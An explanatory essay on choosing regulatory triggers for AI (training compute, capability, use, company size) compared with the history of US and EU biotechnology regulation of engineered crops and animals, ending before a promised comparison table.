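# Regulating AI by capability, use or training process, and what biotechnology regulation teaches

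## What a law can attach to: how a thing was made, what it can do, how it is used, who made it

A law that regulates a technology must define which cases it covers. In biotechnology, what brings a case under the law is usually called the regulatory trigger. *Plants Developed by New Genetic Modification Techniques* (Eckerstorfer, Engelhard and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for the definitions that determine which organisms a country's biosafety rules cover. For artificial intelligence, the term can be widened slightly to mean the fact that brings a product, an AI model, an activity or a company under a rule.

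Biotechnology regulators have argued since the 1970s over what should trigger regulation. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote guidelines then that applied only to work with recombinant DNA, a new technique for cutting and splicing DNA from different organisms. *Tales of Woe* (Miller, 2019), a polemic against those guidelines and their successors, calls this the field's original sin, because nearly identical organisms bred by older methods faced no comparable restrictions. The United States, the European Union and Canada later built permanent frameworks with different triggers. AI lawmakers have faced the same choice since general-purpose AI models arrived, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into their own systems.

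### Four places to put the trigger

A law with a process-based trigger applies to things because of how they were made. Australia's gene technology law, a clear example, covers any organism "modified by gene technology", along with descendants that inherit the resulting traits, unless the regulations exempt it. According to *20 Years of Legislation*, a review of the Australian scheme, whether the law applies does not depend on the outcome of the modification. EU law on genetically modified organisms works in broadly the same way. The AI counterpart is a threshold on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, imposes extra duties above 10^25 operations.

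A product-based trigger depends on the traits of the finished organism, whatever technique produced them. Canada, for example, regulates "plants with novel traits". *Regulatory challenges and global trade implications of genome editing in agriculture* explains that a trait is novel if it is new to the local environment and could affect the plant's safety for people or the environment, so a trait from ordinary breeding can qualify as easily as one from gene editing. For AI, the corresponding trigger is capability-based and depends on what a model can do, as measured or reasonably expected. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, defines a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its scores across a wide range of capability benchmarks are at most twelve months behind the best available. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google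 DeepMind each include capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks. These are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its security and deployment controls.

A law can also attach to the purpose of a product. In the United States, Eckerstorfer and colleagues report, the Food and Drug Administration regulates mosquitoes modified to carry less disease, while since 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency has regulated mosquitoes modified to shrink the mosquito population. Both could be the same species. Similarly, a use-based AI law might cover software when employers use it in hiring or banks use it in lending, but not when the same software is used for other purposes. Texas legislators considered one such bill, HB 1709, until March 2025, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) use it as their example of a use-based law in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*.

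Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer an entity-based trigger, which depends on features of the company. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. Biotechnology has no well-known equivalent. The nearest is the NIH guidelines, which bind institutions that take NIH money for recombinant DNA research. Ball and Ramakrishnan's precedent comes from finance, where a bank's duties depend partly on its size. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, whose products regulators approve one at a time. Their reason is that a drug that has already shipped seldom becomes riskier because of something its maker does next, whereas a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous.

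The terms of the crop debate roughly match those of AI regulation. "Process" in the crop debate corresponds to compute and training method in AI, "product" corresponds to capability, and "use" means the same in both. Compute belongs with process because it describes how a model was made, and a developer can report it without testing what the model can do. AI writers sometimes classify it differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan call a compute threshold "model-based", and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, classifies it under cost. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) is closer to the crop usage, calling the trigger of the 2023 US executive order on AI "input-oriented". The match is imperfect because gene technology was either used to make a plant or not, and knowing that it was used reveals little about the plant. Compute varies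 in amount, and larger amounts have tended to go with more able models, so a compute threshold carries some information about the finished model.

Actual laws also mix the types. Eckerstorfer and colleagues compared nine countries and the EU and found that process-based and product-based frameworks each have features of the other. Argentina's rules, for example, are triggered by how a plant was made, but they exclude plants that retain no transgenic modification in their final form.

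### The genetic techniques

For crops, the process question is usually which of three techniques the breeder used. In transgenic insertion, a scientist splices a gene from another organism, usually an unrelated species, into the plant's DNA. In random mutagenesis, breeders expose seeds or cells to radiation or chemicals, which alter the plant's own DNA at unpredictable places, and then select offspring with a useful change. In gene editing, an enzyme, such as the one in the CRISPR system, cuts the DNA at a chosen site, and the result depends on how the cell repairs the cut. Without further intervention, the repair tends to introduce a small random error at that spot (SDN-1, after "site-directed nuclease", the cutting enzyme). If the scientist supplies a template, the repair can copy in a specific small change (SDN-2) or a longer stretch of foreign DNA (SDN-3). An SDN-3 plant is much like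 an older transgenic one, while an SDN-1 plant, as *Rethinking gene-edited crop regulation* points out, can be indistinguishable from a conventionally bred one. That overlap is the main argument for regulating the product rather than the process. The opposing argument is that an editing tool can also make unintended changes elsewhere in the genome, so the method may still matter to a risk assessor.

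### Training compute and how to estimate it

For AI, the usual process question is how much arithmetic the training run took. A developer feeds the model text in the form of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts, and the training software adjusts its parameters, the numerical values that determine its output, to reduce the error. The unit for all this arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) gives an approximation that needs only two numbers:

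C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the model to find the adjustments takes about four. The formula suits dense language models, in which every parameter is used to process every token.

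Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

And one with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The smaller model is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the larger one is at nearly four times that. Neither reaches 10^26, the threshold in the since-revoked 2023 US order. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, which is too small to move either model across the EU threshold.

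A developer can also calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

Deciding which compute to count is harder than measuring it. Under the Commission's general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities counts towards the EU threshold. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by a model), unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Safety evaluations and exploratory research do not count. A developer may also leave out the compute used to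 train the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns from the outputs of an existing and often larger one. A small model can therefore gain capabilities from a parent trained with compute far above the threshold while its own total stays well below it.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pre-training, the large initial run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to total training compute. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan cited industry estimates that post-training took 10 to 20% of the training budget, and many observers expected the share to rise. The choice of definition mattered little in 2024, but it can now determine whether a model near the threshold is covered.

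### What a trigger gets wrong

Training compute is a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the risk a law is concerned with. Heim and Koessler defend its use but acknowledge that the connection is indirect. Compute correlates with loss (a measure of the model's prediction errors), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, and each correlation is imperfect. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make a more fundamental objection in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. People use the same model to write children's stories and to draft legal documents, and such different uses mostly share technical features, like compute and size, which match no particular harm. This objection seems strongest for harms that depend on context, such as bias in hiring. It has less force against dangers that come with general ability, such as skill at breaking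 into computers. Heim and Koessler largely agree about the context-dependent harms, for which they favour rules on applications.

Any proxy leads to two kinds of mistake. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 products are hazardous, and that a trigger selects 100 products for review, including 15 of the hazardous ones. The trigger is under-inclusive because it misses five hazardous products, and over-inclusive because regulators must review 85 harmless ones. It still does far better than chance, since 100 products picked at random would include about two hazardous ones. A looser trigger might select 300 products, including 19 of the hazardous ones. It would catch four more hazardous products but add 196 needless reviews. If a review means a week of paperwork, most people would choose the looser trigger. If it means years of field trials, the choice is less obvious, because small firms may give up on harmless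 products.

The answer also depends on what happens to a product after selection. Some thresholds select cases for scrutiny while others decide the outcome, and arguments about thresholds often confuse the two. In its ecological risk assessments, one of Heim and Koessler's examples, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration. If it does, a fuller assessment follows, which may find nothing wrong. Under the US limit on lead in children's products, an example from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, an accessible part with more than 100 parts per million of lead fails without further assessment.

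A crude proxy is tolerable in the first role because the second stage corrects false alarms. Heim and Koessler use this reasoning to support compute as an "initial filter" that brings a model to the regulator's attention. They would rely mainly on capability tests and risk assessments to determine which safeguards the developer needs. But a second stage cannot correct misses. In the invented example, nobody reviews the five hazardous products that the trigger missed.

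Crop regulation supports this distinction. Eckerstorfer and colleagues found that regulators assess risk on very similar principles in all ten jurisdictions, whichever trigger brought the plant under regulation. Authorities with process-based triggers still study the plant's traits, and those in Canada and the United States still ask how the developer made it. The type of trigger also doesn't determine how strict the rules are. *Scientific mistakes from the agri-food biotech critics*, which argues fiercely for product-based rules, notes that such rules could require more tests or fewer. The trigger matters most for plants near the boundary, because those on one side may need a full assessment and those on the other none.

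### Checking early, and staying accurate

Besides closeness to risk, a legislator has to consider practical matters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* includes among these when a quantity can first be measured and whether outsiders can verify it. Process can be assessed early, since a breeder knows the technique from the start and an AI developer can estimate compute before training begins. That leaves time to secure the model against theft during training. Capability can't be tested until there is a model, and evidence about actual use comes only after deployment. A company's spending is on its books throughout, but it is weak evidence about any one model.

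The triggers also differ in how easy they are to verify. Cloud companies can see how much compute a customer uses, and outsiders can rerun a capability test, but an inspector may find no trace of the technique used to make a small edit in a plant. Firms' own statements are a weak substitute for outside checks. The California working group cites earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that a rule may achieve little if companies alone determine whether it covers them.

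Triggers also become outdated as technology changes. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would pass a threshold set at ten times their current compute in about twenty months. Meanwhile, better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold can end up covering unremarkable models while missing capable ones. Definitions based on technique can become outdated suddenly when a new technique appears. Legislators wrote most GMO laws in the 1980s and 1990s with gene insertion in mind, and when gene editing arrived, it was unclear in several countries whether those laws applied. The one-year rule in *Frontier AI Auditing* adjusts automatically as the field advances, but the paper acknowledges problems with any single cut-off and notes that regulators more often choose compute, revenue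 or spending.

No trigger is best on every count, and judging how much each weakness matters requires evidence from actual regimes. Which trigger tracks risk most closely while still letting a regulator check it early and rely on it after the technology changes?

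## The United States from 1986: a product principle applied through process triggers

In July 1974, when recombinant DNA was only a few years old, a group of scientists who worked with it, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, asked colleagues to postpone some kinds of experiment. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss how the work could safely resume. One fear was that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger, so that riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and host bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. The NIH took the same approach in the guidelines it issued in June 1976.

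A trigger based on technique made some sense in 1976, because there were no products yet to judge. The guidelines were strict. According to Miller, researchers needed prior approval from the NIH and a local biosafety committee to release a recombinant organism outdoors or to grow one in a fermenter holding more than ten litres. The NIH relaxed the rules several times as experiments passed without harm. But the NIH was a research agency, and by the early 1980s companies wanted to put engineered bacteria and plants into fields.

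### Old laws for a new technique

The Reagan administration decided against a new statute. On 26 June 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the field among three agencies under laws they already administered. The motive was partly commercial. When it announced the president's approval of the framework, the White House (1986) described biotechnology as a future "major industrial force" and the United States as the world leader in it.

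As the Congressional Research Service explains in *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), the Department of Agriculture (USDA) handles risks to plant health, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handles pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles the safety of food and animal feed. More than one agency may have jurisdiction, depending on the product's characteristics and intended use. For example, all three regulate maize that makes its own insecticide. The framework's central principle is that agencies should regulate products according to their characteristics and risks, whatever process produced them.

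Old laws were an awkward way to apply that principle. Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, pointed out that Congress had designed them for the end products of technology, not for scientific research. Each agency also had authority only over the categories in its own statutes, and none of these was "engineered organism", so each agency looked for an existing category that would fit.

Miller gives the example of *Pseudomonas syringae*, a bacterium that lives on many plants and carries a protein that promotes frost damage. Researchers removed the gene for the protein, hoping that farmers could spray the altered bacteria on crops to displace the ordinary kind. The EPA classified the altered bacterium as a pesticide because the ordinary one it would displace was a pest. Miller finds this absurd, and suggests that by the same logic a dustbin lid that keeps out raccoons would be a pesticide.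 However, the EPA needed the classification to regulate the bacterium under its pesticide law.

Nobody was responsible for keeping such classifications in line with the principle. A committee existed to coordinate the agencies, but it had no power to supervise them or review their decisions (Hoffmann, 1989).

### Two reports on technique and risk

The scientific case for the principle rested largely on two reports, both of which Miller quotes. In 1987 a National Academy of Sciences committee found no evidence of hazards unique to recombinant DNA techniques or to moving genes between unrelated organisms. It concluded that engineered organisms pose risks "the same in kind" as other organisms do. In 1989 the National Research Council, the Academy's operating arm, published a longer report on field tests. Its committee expected engineered crops to pose the same risks as classically bred crops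 with similar traits, and said that breeders using the newer methods would know more precisely what they had put into the plant. It proposed that regulators assessing a field trial ask how familiar they were with the organism and its surroundings, whether the experimenter could confine the organism, and what harm it might do if it persisted.

Both committees concluded that a plant with a harmful trait is harmful however the breeder made it, but neither found that engineered crops are safe as a class. Their conclusion supports an exemption for engineered plants only if one also believes that the risks of conventional breeding are acceptable. The 1989 committee did believe this, and called classically bred plants "manageable by accepted standards".

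In 2002 another Academy committee disagreed. It accepted that genetic engineering creates no new categories of risk but found the assumption that all conventionally bred crops have acceptable risks "not scientifically justified". If so, the similarity between the two methods is as much a reason to scrutinize conventional crops more as to scrutinize engineered ones less. The committee also considered genetic engineering a justifiable trigger for a first review, much as EU law does. The outcome of a later lawsuit over USDA's rules depended partly on this disagreement, and the ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024), quotes both sides.

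### Part 340 and the plant-pest test

USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) issued its rule, known as part 340 after its place in the federal code, in 1987. It did so under statutes of 1912 and 1957, which Congress merged into the Plant Protection Act in 2000. Those statutes gave APHIS authority over plant pests, which are organisms that can injure plants or cause disease in them. Maize is not a plant pest, so APHIS needed a reason to treat engineered maize as a possible plant pest.

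It found one in the way scientists then moved genes. They usually used *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants by inserting some of its own DNA into their cells. Scientists removed the tumour genes, put in the gene they wanted, and let the bacterium deliver it. Many also used a short piece of DNA from a plant virus to switch the new gene on. Both the bacterium and the virus are plant pests. USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) explains that, under part 340, an engineered organism is a "regulated article" if the donor of the DNA, its recipient or the vector that carried it is a plant pest. APHIS can also regulate an engineered organism that it has reason to believe is a plant pest.

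A developer who was unsure whether a plant was regulated could send APHIS an "Am I Regulated?" inquiry. If the answer was no, part 340 imposed no further requirements. If it was yes, the developer needed a permit to import the plant, move it between states or grow it outdoors, although some plants qualified for a quicker notification. To sell the plant freely, the developer had to petition for "nonregulated status", with data showing that the plant was unlikely to pose a greater pest risk than a comparable unmodified plant. If APHIS agreed that the plant was not a pest, it had to stop regulating the plant entirely, because the statute gave it no further authority. The burden of proof was on the developer, which APHIS's lawyers later described as a presumption of "plant pest risk, until proven otherwise".

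The presumption had little to do with the plant's new trait. The fragments of pest DNA in a finished crop do not cause disease and mainly indicate which tools the scientist used. This hardly mattered until scientists began to use other tools, because the rule had covered most engineered plants while nearly everyone used the same ones.

Scotts, a lawn-care company, developed a Kentucky bluegrass that survives the weedkiller glyphosate. Its scientists inserted DNA from other plants using a gene gun, which fires DNA-coated metal particles into plant cells. Neither the donor plants nor bluegrass is a pest, and the metal particles are not organisms, so APHIS told Scotts in July 2011 that part 340 did not cover the grass.

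A regulator concerned with traits would probably have wanted to review the bluegrass more closely. Bluegrass is a perennial that spreads by seed and underground stems, and glyphosate tolerance makes it harder to remove where it is unwanted. A similar Scotts plant, a glyphosate-tolerant creeping bentgrass, had already escaped from field trials in Oregon. The rule covered the bentgrass because, unlike the bluegrass, it contained pest DNA, and in 2007 Scotts agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty over its handling of the trials.

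Opponents of the bluegrass asked APHIS to use its separate power over noxious weeds instead. APHIS refused because it did not think Kentucky bluegrass was harmful enough to justify federal controls. Its weed rules also apply equally to the engineered and ordinary versions of a plant, so restricting the new grass would have meant restricting ordinary lawn grass too.

The other well-known case is a white button mushroom edited to brown more slowly. Yinong Yang, a plant pathologist at Pennsylvania State University, used CRISPR to delete a few DNA letters from one of the genes for an enzyme that causes browning. He asked APHIS about the mushroom in October 2015. It contained no foreign DNA, so there was no donor to consider, and the mushroom is not a plant pest. APHIS replied in April 2016 that part 340 did not apply. This was the first CRISPR-edited organism it had cleared in this way.

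The mushroom seems a much better candidate for exemption than the bluegrass. Small deletions often happen naturally, and slower browning seems unlikely to threaten other plants. But under part 340 the two cases are nearly the same, because neither developer used pest DNA. In a 2017 proposal, APHIS described its definition of a genetically engineered organism as both overinclusive and underinclusive, and warned that potentially harmful plants "may entirely escape regulation" if developers used no pest DNA.

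### The SECURE rule and its exemptions

By then APHIS had been trying to revise part 340 for over a decade. In 2008 it proposed to consider weed risk as well as pest risk. It received more than 88,000 comments and withdrew the proposal in 2015. Its 2017 proposal combined a review of weed risk with an exemption for plants that traditional breeding could have produced, but APHIS withdrew it within ten months. The third attempt succeeded, and APHIS published the SECURE (Sustainable, Ecological, Consistent, Uniform, Responsible, Efficient) rule in May 2020. According to APHIS's *Revised Biotechnology Regulations (Previously SECURE Rule)*, the rule shifted the focus from the method used to produce an organism to the organism's properties.

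SECURE abandoned the pest-DNA test and covered engineered plants generally, with three main exemptions:

- plants with a single change that conventional breeding could have produced, such as a deletion left by the plant's own repair of a cut, a swap of one DNA letter, or a gene already present in the plant's gene pool;
- plants in which the combination of species, trait and biochemical mechanism was one that APHIS had already reviewed and found to pose no pest risk;
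- plants that APHIS had already cleared through "Am I Regulated?" inquiries.

Developers could decide for themselves whether an exemption applied, and could ask APHIS to confirm it in writing. Plants without an exemption went through a new screening review, in which APHIS looked for a plausible way the plant could increase pest risk. USDA reported that reviews under the revised process took about 41 days on average.

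This was closer to the product principle, though technique still mattered. The rule applied only to engineered plants, and the first exemption depended on the kind of change to the DNA, not on the resulting trait. SECURE was also stricter than the old rule in one respect, since avoiding pest DNA would no longer have been enough to keep a new gene-gun plant like the bluegrass outside the rule.

APHIS defended the rule by citing its thirty years of assessing petitions. It had concluded that the introduced trait was the most reliable indicator of whether a plant might do harm, and that it could usually judge this without field-test data. According to the Congressional Research Service, reactions were mixed. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, complained that "a majority of GE and gene-edited plants now will escape any oversight". Grain and feed businesses worried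 about transparency and disruption to trade. The National Corn Growers Association welcomed the changes but expected more streamlining to follow.

### Why the court set the rule aside

A coalition of farm and public-interest groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato vacated the whole rule. He objected on two points, both because APHIS had failed to explain its reasoning. He did not object to regulating products instead of processes.

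The first concerned weed risk, which APHIS had proposed adding to part 340 in both 2008 and 2017, and which USDA's inspector general had recommended adding in 2005 and 2015. The 2020 rule left weed risk out as a trigger, and APHIS did not answer its own earlier arguments for including it. Donato accepted that the Plant Protection Act let APHIS make this choice, but held that the agency had to give reasons.

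The second was the exemption for plants that conventional breeding could have produced. APHIS had relied on the 1989 committee's view that the risks of conventional breeding are manageable, without acknowledging that the 2002 committee had rejected that view. Donato sided with the agency on other points. He found it sufficient that APHIS had acknowledged the 2002 committee's argument for an initial review of every engineered crop and explained why it disagreed. He also left open whether APHIS could adopt the breeding exemption again with a proper explanation.

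The ruling applied only from its own date. By then at least 99 plants had received exemptions, and Donato thought it would be chaotic to reopen past decisions. Donato had faulted SECURE partly for leaving out weed risk, but the older rule that the ruling restored has no weed trigger either, and plants made without pest DNA can again fall outside it.

### The position in late 2026

The pre-2020 rule still governs. According to its *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, APHIS resumed the old procedures for permits and "Am I Regulated?" inquiries on 8 January 2025, for notifications on 7 February and for petitions on 3 March. Exemption confirmations, screening decisions and active permits issued before the ruling remain valid.

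APHIS used the petition procedure throughout the autumn of 2026. In September, *USDA APHIS Deregulates Engineered American Chestnut for Blight Tolerance* (Crop Biotech Update, 2026) reported that APHIS had deregulated a tree whose university developers first petitioned in 2020. APHIS deregulated a red-flowered marigold in October, according to *APHIS Deregulates African Marigold Engineered to Produce Red Flowers* (Bergeson, 2026). On 9 November it announced a petition from the seed company Pioneer for insect-resistant maize. APHIS compared the maize with the unmodified variety in its draft assessment and found it unlikely to pose a greater pest risk, according to *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026).

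In June 2026 USDA's APHIS sent the White House budget office an interim rule that would change the system again. According to a planning notice quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026), the rule would exempt plants and microbes that the EPA already regulates, as well as products that USDA has already cleared.

A month earlier the department had asked the public whether it should keep distinguishing engineered organisms from conventional ones at all. It was asking, it said, because decades of assessments had revealed no distinct set of risks from engineered plants and microorganisms. One option was to drop part 340 and rely on part 330, the general rules for plant pests and biological control organisms. Since most crops are neither, this could leave most engineered crops outside APHIS's biotechnology controls. The Weed Science Society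 of America's *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), a comment published on its website, urged APHIS to keep part 340 unless the unit that would take over first developed a comparable science-based framework.

### Animals as carriers of a drug

The FDA regulates engineered animals under the legal definition of a drug, which includes articles other than food that are "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body" of humans or other animals. In guidance issued in 2009, the FDA reasoned that DNA inserted into an animal's genome meets this definition, so a developer needs approval for the DNA before selling the animal or its descendants as food. In January 2017 the agency proposed to treat gene-edited animals the same way, including those with no foreign DNA. Conventionally bred animals do not need this approval, and neither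 do most foods from engineered plants, for which the FDA runs a voluntary consultation.

The AquAdvantage salmon was the first engineered animal approved as food. It carries a growth-hormone gene from Chinook salmon and a DNA switch from another fish, the ocean pout, that keeps the gene active all year, so it reaches market size in roughly half the usual time. Its developer, AquaBounty, opened a file with the FDA in 1995, and the agency approved the salmon on 19 November 2015. The company spent part of those twenty years producing the required studies, but FDA staff had concluded by September 2010 that the fish was safe to eat.

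The long review did not settle the environmental question, which drug law addresses only indirectly. Environmental and fishing groups sued, and a federal court in California upheld the FDA's authority over the salmon in 2019. In 2020 the same court ruled that the agency had not properly considered what would happen if the fish escaped and established themselves in the wild.

The virus-resistant pig is a closer comparison with the mushroom. Porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome is a serious viral disease, and the virus needs a protein called CD163 to infect pigs' cells. The breeding company PIC used CRISPR to remove the part of the protein that the virus depends on. Researchers led from the University of Missouri had reported resistant pigs in December 2015, and the FDA approved PIC's version on 30 April 2025. The more than nine years in between included breeding and PIC's own tests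 as well as the FDA's review, so they overstate the regulatory delay. Still, Yang, who had also only deleted some of the organism's own DNA, got his answer about the mushroom in less than six months.

Miller calls the FDA's animal regime illogical and over-regulated. The agency's main reason for it is the risk of unintended changes. For example, the company Recombinetics edited cattle to be hornless and believed the edit had made no other changes. In 2019, FDA scientists re-examined the genome data and found stray bacterial DNA left over from the editing procedure, including antibiotic-resistance genes. This is evidence for checking the DNA of edited animals, but it does not show that the check has to take years.

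The FDA does have a faster route. In March 2022 it decided not to require approval for two cattle edited to have short, heat-tolerant coats, or for their offspring, because the change matched mutations that already occur in some conventional breeds. It based that decision on the particular alteration and its likely effects. The developer still had to submit data first because the cattle were gene-edited.

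## The European Union on modified plants: the 2001 directive, the 2018 ruling and the gene-editing reform

American officials said they would regulate products, but the old laws they used often depended on technique. European legislators openly made regulation depend on the technique used to modify an organism. Directive 2001/18, which replaced a 1990 directive, governs the release of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) into the environment, from field trials to commercial sale.

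### Technique as the trigger, with one large exemption

Under the directive, an organism counts as a GMO because of how its genetic material was altered, regardless of the resulting trait. This definition is broader than common usage and includes random mutagenesis, which breeders have used since the 1950s. But Annex I B exempts the products of that technique. ANSES, the French agency for food and environmental safety, explains the arrangement in its *Analyse scientifique de l'annexe I de la proposition de règlement* (2023). A wheat variety bred with radiation is legally the product of genetic modification, but GMO law does not apply to it.

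A modified plant without an exemption needs consent under the directive before anyone grows it outdoors. Regulations adopted in 2003 also require authorisation for its use in food or animal feed. The developer has to assess the risks to health and the environment, supply a laboratory method for identifying the plant, and normally submit a plan for monitoring its effects after release. Once the plant is on the market, the 2003 regulations require labelling and tracing so that food companies and shoppers can tell what they are buying.

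Politics has also affected approvals. The EU froze new approvals from about 1998 to 2004, and the World Trade Organization ruled on the resulting dispute in 2006. EU farmers grow few modified crops, and since 2015 member states have been able to opt out of growing them.

### Why regulate the technique

One reason to use a process trigger is uncertainty. To select plants by trait, a regulator has to know which traits are dangerous, and nobody has a complete list when a technique is new. Use of the technique can then serve as a sign that there is little experience to draw on. EU legislators still reason this way. The European Parliament and Council's *Plants Obtained by Certain New Genomic Techniques and Their Products* (2026), which will relax the rules for some edited plants, leaves animals, fungi and microorganisms under the old rules because knowledge about them is "more limited".

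The same law also invokes the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act before anyone has proved harm. In practice, the developer has to produce the evidence. The weakness of this approach is that scrutiny does not fall automatically as experience grows. In the United States, the NIH relaxed its guidelines several times within a few years, whereas the EU needed a court case, a long study and three years of legislative work to change its rules for edited plants.

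Consumer choice is a different kind of reason because it does not depend on risk. Organic farmers in the EU may not use GMOs, and some shoppers avoid modified food whatever scientists conclude about its safety. These people want to know how breeders made a plant, which evidence about its traits would not tell them. This is a good argument for a label but a weaker one for years of safety studies, which a shopper who objects to the technique would presumably consider irrelevant.

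### Case C-528/16: does the exemption cover gene editing?

Legislators in 2001 exempted mutagenesis, which changes a plant's own DNA and which breeders then mostly carried out with radiation or chemicals. CRISPR editing, which scientists first described in 2012, can also change a plant's own DNA. A dispute between the French government and a group that included the Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, brought before the Court of Justice of the European Union the question of whether the exemption also covered the newer methods.

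On 25 July 2018 the Court held that the directive applies to organisms made by mutagenesis methods that appeared, or mostly developed, after its adoption. The Court drew on the directive's recitals, the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law. The dividing line is therefore the age of the method. By 2001 radiation breeding had been used for decades and gene editing had almost no history of use, so the date roughly separates methods with a track record from methods without one.

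However, the date gives no information about the change in the plant. Suppose two breeders want a tomato that lacks the same five DNA letters in one gene. The first irradiates seeds, screens thousands of seedlings, finds one with the deletion and crosses it with ordinary plants until the other mutations are gone. She needs no GMO approval. The second makes the deletion with CRISPR and needs full authorisation, followed by labelling and tracing, even though the two finished tomatoes might have identical DNA.

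The evidence on unintended changes gives little support to this line. ANSES, which went on to criticise the plans for reform, accepts that gene editing causes far fewer stray mutations than random mutagenesis. One study it cites found that bread wheat treated with a mutagenic chemical had an average of 5,351 mutations per plant line in the protein-coding part of the genome alone. But ANSES adds that breeders who use random methods remove most of the unwanted mutations as they select and cross plants, and that those who use editing may not do the same.

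The case for the line is stronger when one considers what breeders can do on purpose. In one experiment, researchers used CRISPR to alter up to 35 of the 45 wheat genes for alpha-gliadin, one of the proteins in gluten. Breeders could not get that result by conventional means. Because the technique makes new kinds of plant possible, there is reason to examine some of the plants it produces, but little reason to examine a tomato missing five letters of DNA.

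### Edits that leave no trace

The ruling was also difficult to enforce. A laboratory can usually detect a transgenic crop by looking for the inserted foreign gene. It can also find a small deletion if it knows which DNA sequence to look for, but when the resulting sequences are identical, no analytical method can show whether an editing tool, radiation or chance caused the deletion. The European Network of GMO Laboratories confirmed this in a 2023 report that the European Parliament and Council cite in their recitals.

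This makes it hard for applicants to supply a method for identifying the plant, as the law requires. It also means that border inspectors have to rely on paperwork, which may not exist. Some countries do not regulate small edits, and the United States has exempted some of them, so an exporter may have no reason to record which technique a breeder used. A developer can therefore avoid the full cost of authorisation by not declaring an edited plant, with little risk of discovery.

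In November 2019 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, asked for a study of the legal position. The European Commission published the study in April 2021, concluding that EU GMO law was not fit for regulating plants made with some newer techniques, because the required risk assessments could be disproportionate or inadequate and the rules were hard to enforce. The Commission proposed a new regulation on 5 July 2023.

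### The reform and its test of equivalence

The reform covers plants made by two of the methods that EU law calls new genomic techniques (NGTs). In targeted mutagenesis, scientists change the plant's own DNA at chosen places. In cisgenesis, they insert DNA that breeders could also have brought in by crossing, for example from a wild relative. The law divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and GMO law will no longer apply to them. Category 2 covers the rest, which remain under GMO law with some adjustments.

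A numerical test separates the two categories. In the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2023), a plant passed if it differed from its parent by no more than 20 genetic changes of permitted types. The final version keeps the number but applies it differently. Its main conditions are these:

- in targeted mutagenesis, each change either swaps or inserts no more than 20 DNA letters or deletes any number of them, and no protein-coding sequence contains more than three such changes;
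- in cisgenesis, the change inserts or substitutes a continuous stretch of DNA from the breeders' gene pool, or moves or inverts a stretch of the plant's own DNA, and it either interrupts none of the plant's genes or produces a combination that already occurs in that gene pool;
- the plant contains no more than 20 changes per "monoploid genome", meaning one basic set of chromosomes.

The number 20 therefore limits both the length of an insertion and the number of changes. Unlike the proposal, the final law also excludes a plant from category 1 if its developer meant to give it tolerance to herbicides or the ability to produce a known insecticidal substance. The Parliament asked for this exclusion, according to a press release reproduced in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*.

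A developer needs an official decision that a plant is in category 1. Before a field trial in the EU, the developer sends DNA data and other evidence to a national authority, which has 30 working days to report on whether the plant qualifies. The Commission and other member states then have 20 days to object. If nobody objects, the authority decides within another 10 working days. Otherwise the Commission decides after consulting the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). A developer who skips EU field trials applies to EFSA instead. In both cases officials check only whether the plant meets the criteria, and the European Parliament and Council state that this involves no risk assessment.

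### Running plants through the test

The table compares a conventional mutant with three edited plants.

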